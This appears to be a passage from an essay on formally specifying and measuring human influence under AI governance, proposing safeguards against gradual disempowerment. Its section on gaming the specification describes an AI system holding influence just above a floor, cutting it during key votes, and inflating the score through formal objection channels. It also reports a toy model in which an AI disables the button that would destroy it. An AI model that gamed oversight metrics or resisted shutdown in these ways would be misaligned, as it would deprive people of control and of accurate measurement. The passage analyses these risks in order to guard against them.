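Evaluating the specification separately for each person would prevent this, but it would create more chances for measurement error. Among 1,000 people whose true h is 0.6, about 23 would be measured below 0.5 in any given round. Also, some people, such as young children, have little influence for reasons unrelated to AI.

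Evaluating it for groups is more practical. Averaging over a hundred people reduces the random error to a tenth of that for one person, and the national average can't hide a group's total loss. The loss could still be hidden if the people affected were spread across many groups, so the choice of groups matters. Heitzig and Potham suggest a related extension of their own measure to assess the collective power of groups to attain shared goals, as well as the power of individuals.

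### Gaming the specification

An AI system, or the company that runs it, has a reason to distort h once it gains from a good score or from having as little human involvement as the rules permit. Monitoring h does not create this incentive by itself.

If h starts at 1, such a system could hold it at 0.7 forever without violating any clause. It could also leave people with full influence in 95 of every hundred rounds and lower h to 0.1 in the other five, choosing the rounds in which a parliament votes on a constitution. The specification treats all rounds alike, so it would need a stricter floor for important decisions.

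The system could also influence the measurement. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution sets up a formal channel for objections and then cites it to justify further delegation. A score that counts such channels would rise even as the institution delegated more. Measuring user satisfaction would not avoid the problem. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favoured the answer with more potential to disempower the user.

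A good measure of human power doesn't solve the problem by itself. In one of Heitzig and Potham's toy models, an AI system that pursues their measure usually leaves people a button to pause it but disables the button to destroy it. People can attain more goals with the system's help, so destroying it would count as a permanent loss of human power under this measure, even though many people would regard the ability to destroy it as part of their power.

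Heitzig and Potham respond by maximising only softly. The system chooses actions at random, with probabilities proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is an action's score in bits and β sets how strongly the system maximises. If one action scores 3 bits higher than another, the system chooses it eight times as often with β = 1 and about a billion times as often with β = 10, where any flaw in the measure matters much more. They also mention using the measure as a constraint, for example that long-term human power must never fall below its starting level, but note that there may be no policy that satisfies it.

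It is safer to use the four clauses as a constraint, because a system then gains nothing by exceeding them. It still has a reason to stay just inside the limits if human involvement takes resources. People outside the system should therefore measure h, vary the method, and keep some of the tests secret. Oberman points out that this has a limit too, because the people who run an institution also use AI advice.

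### Delegation by choice

People hand over decisions for good reasons. Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone disempowered for relying on GPS and forgetting how to navigate by the stars, and they regard deference as harmless in many relationships. Boudreaux says his agency has grown in many ways with AI, because he can now write apps and build simulations. If h counts the decisions people make themselves, it will fall in such cases even though nobody has lost anything they value.

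Most of this objection disappears if h measures what people could do instead of what they do. Someone who lets an AI system book their travel keeps their full influence under this measure if they could take the task back tomorrow. The drills help to establish whether they could. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly does not count delegation as disempowerment while people can still revise the arrangement.

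The harder case is a choice that people can't reverse. A town might vote, with full information, to close its planning office for good and leave planning to an AI system. Respecting people's influence arguably means respecting this decision, but the next generation of residents had no vote, and the choice may have been less free than it looked. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms and governments into delegating, so each may agree to something they would all prefer to avoid. Boudreaux adds that millions of individually reasonable delegations can leave nobody in charge.

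The formula can't distinguish a harmful fall in h from a harmless one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* lists distinguishing helpful augmentation from displacement of human influence as an open research problem. A violation should therefore trigger a review instead of counting as proof of harm. The specification could also allow a waiver, for example "whenever the average is more than 0.3 below the reference, people have approved this within the last 50 rounds". Because each approval expires after 50 rounds, later generations get a say, provided they still have enough influence to refuse.

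### Who should choose the numbers

Choosing thresholds and weights can be seen as a technical task. Engineers already set similar limits for voltage and blood glucose, and some numbers here depend on facts. The deadline for recovery should reflect how long it takes to train staff, and the amount of averaging should reflect measurement error. Mathematics also rules out some choices, such as a tier that has no effect, and Heitzig and Potham's axioms determine most of the form of their measure.

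But their axioms leave open six parameters that they call normative, including the one that protects the least powerful. The allowance in the reference clause is normative too. The measurements don't show whether a permanent loss of half of people's influence is acceptable, yet changing the allowance from 0.3 to 0.5 changes whether the specification accepts it. People broadly agree on what counts as damage in electrical engineering, but not on how much influence people should have, or over what.

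*An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022) separates computing the options from choosing among them, which would suit this case. A car that steers sharply back into its lane recovers quickly but may overshoot and leave it again, while a cautious one takes longer but then stays in the lane. The method computes every outcome that no other outcome beats on both speed and durability, without giving the two fixed weights, and a separate decision-maker chooses among them. For human influence, engineers could compute which histories each set of numbers accepts, and a legislature could choose which set to use.

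This division seems better, but a simple majority shouldn't set every number. A majority could choose weights that let a minority lose everything, so some protection for the least powerful should be outside the majority's control. If human influence declines, the people who later revise the numbers will have less power to insist on strict ones, and they may rely on AI advice when they decide. That is a reason to set the limits early and make them harder to loosen than to tighten.
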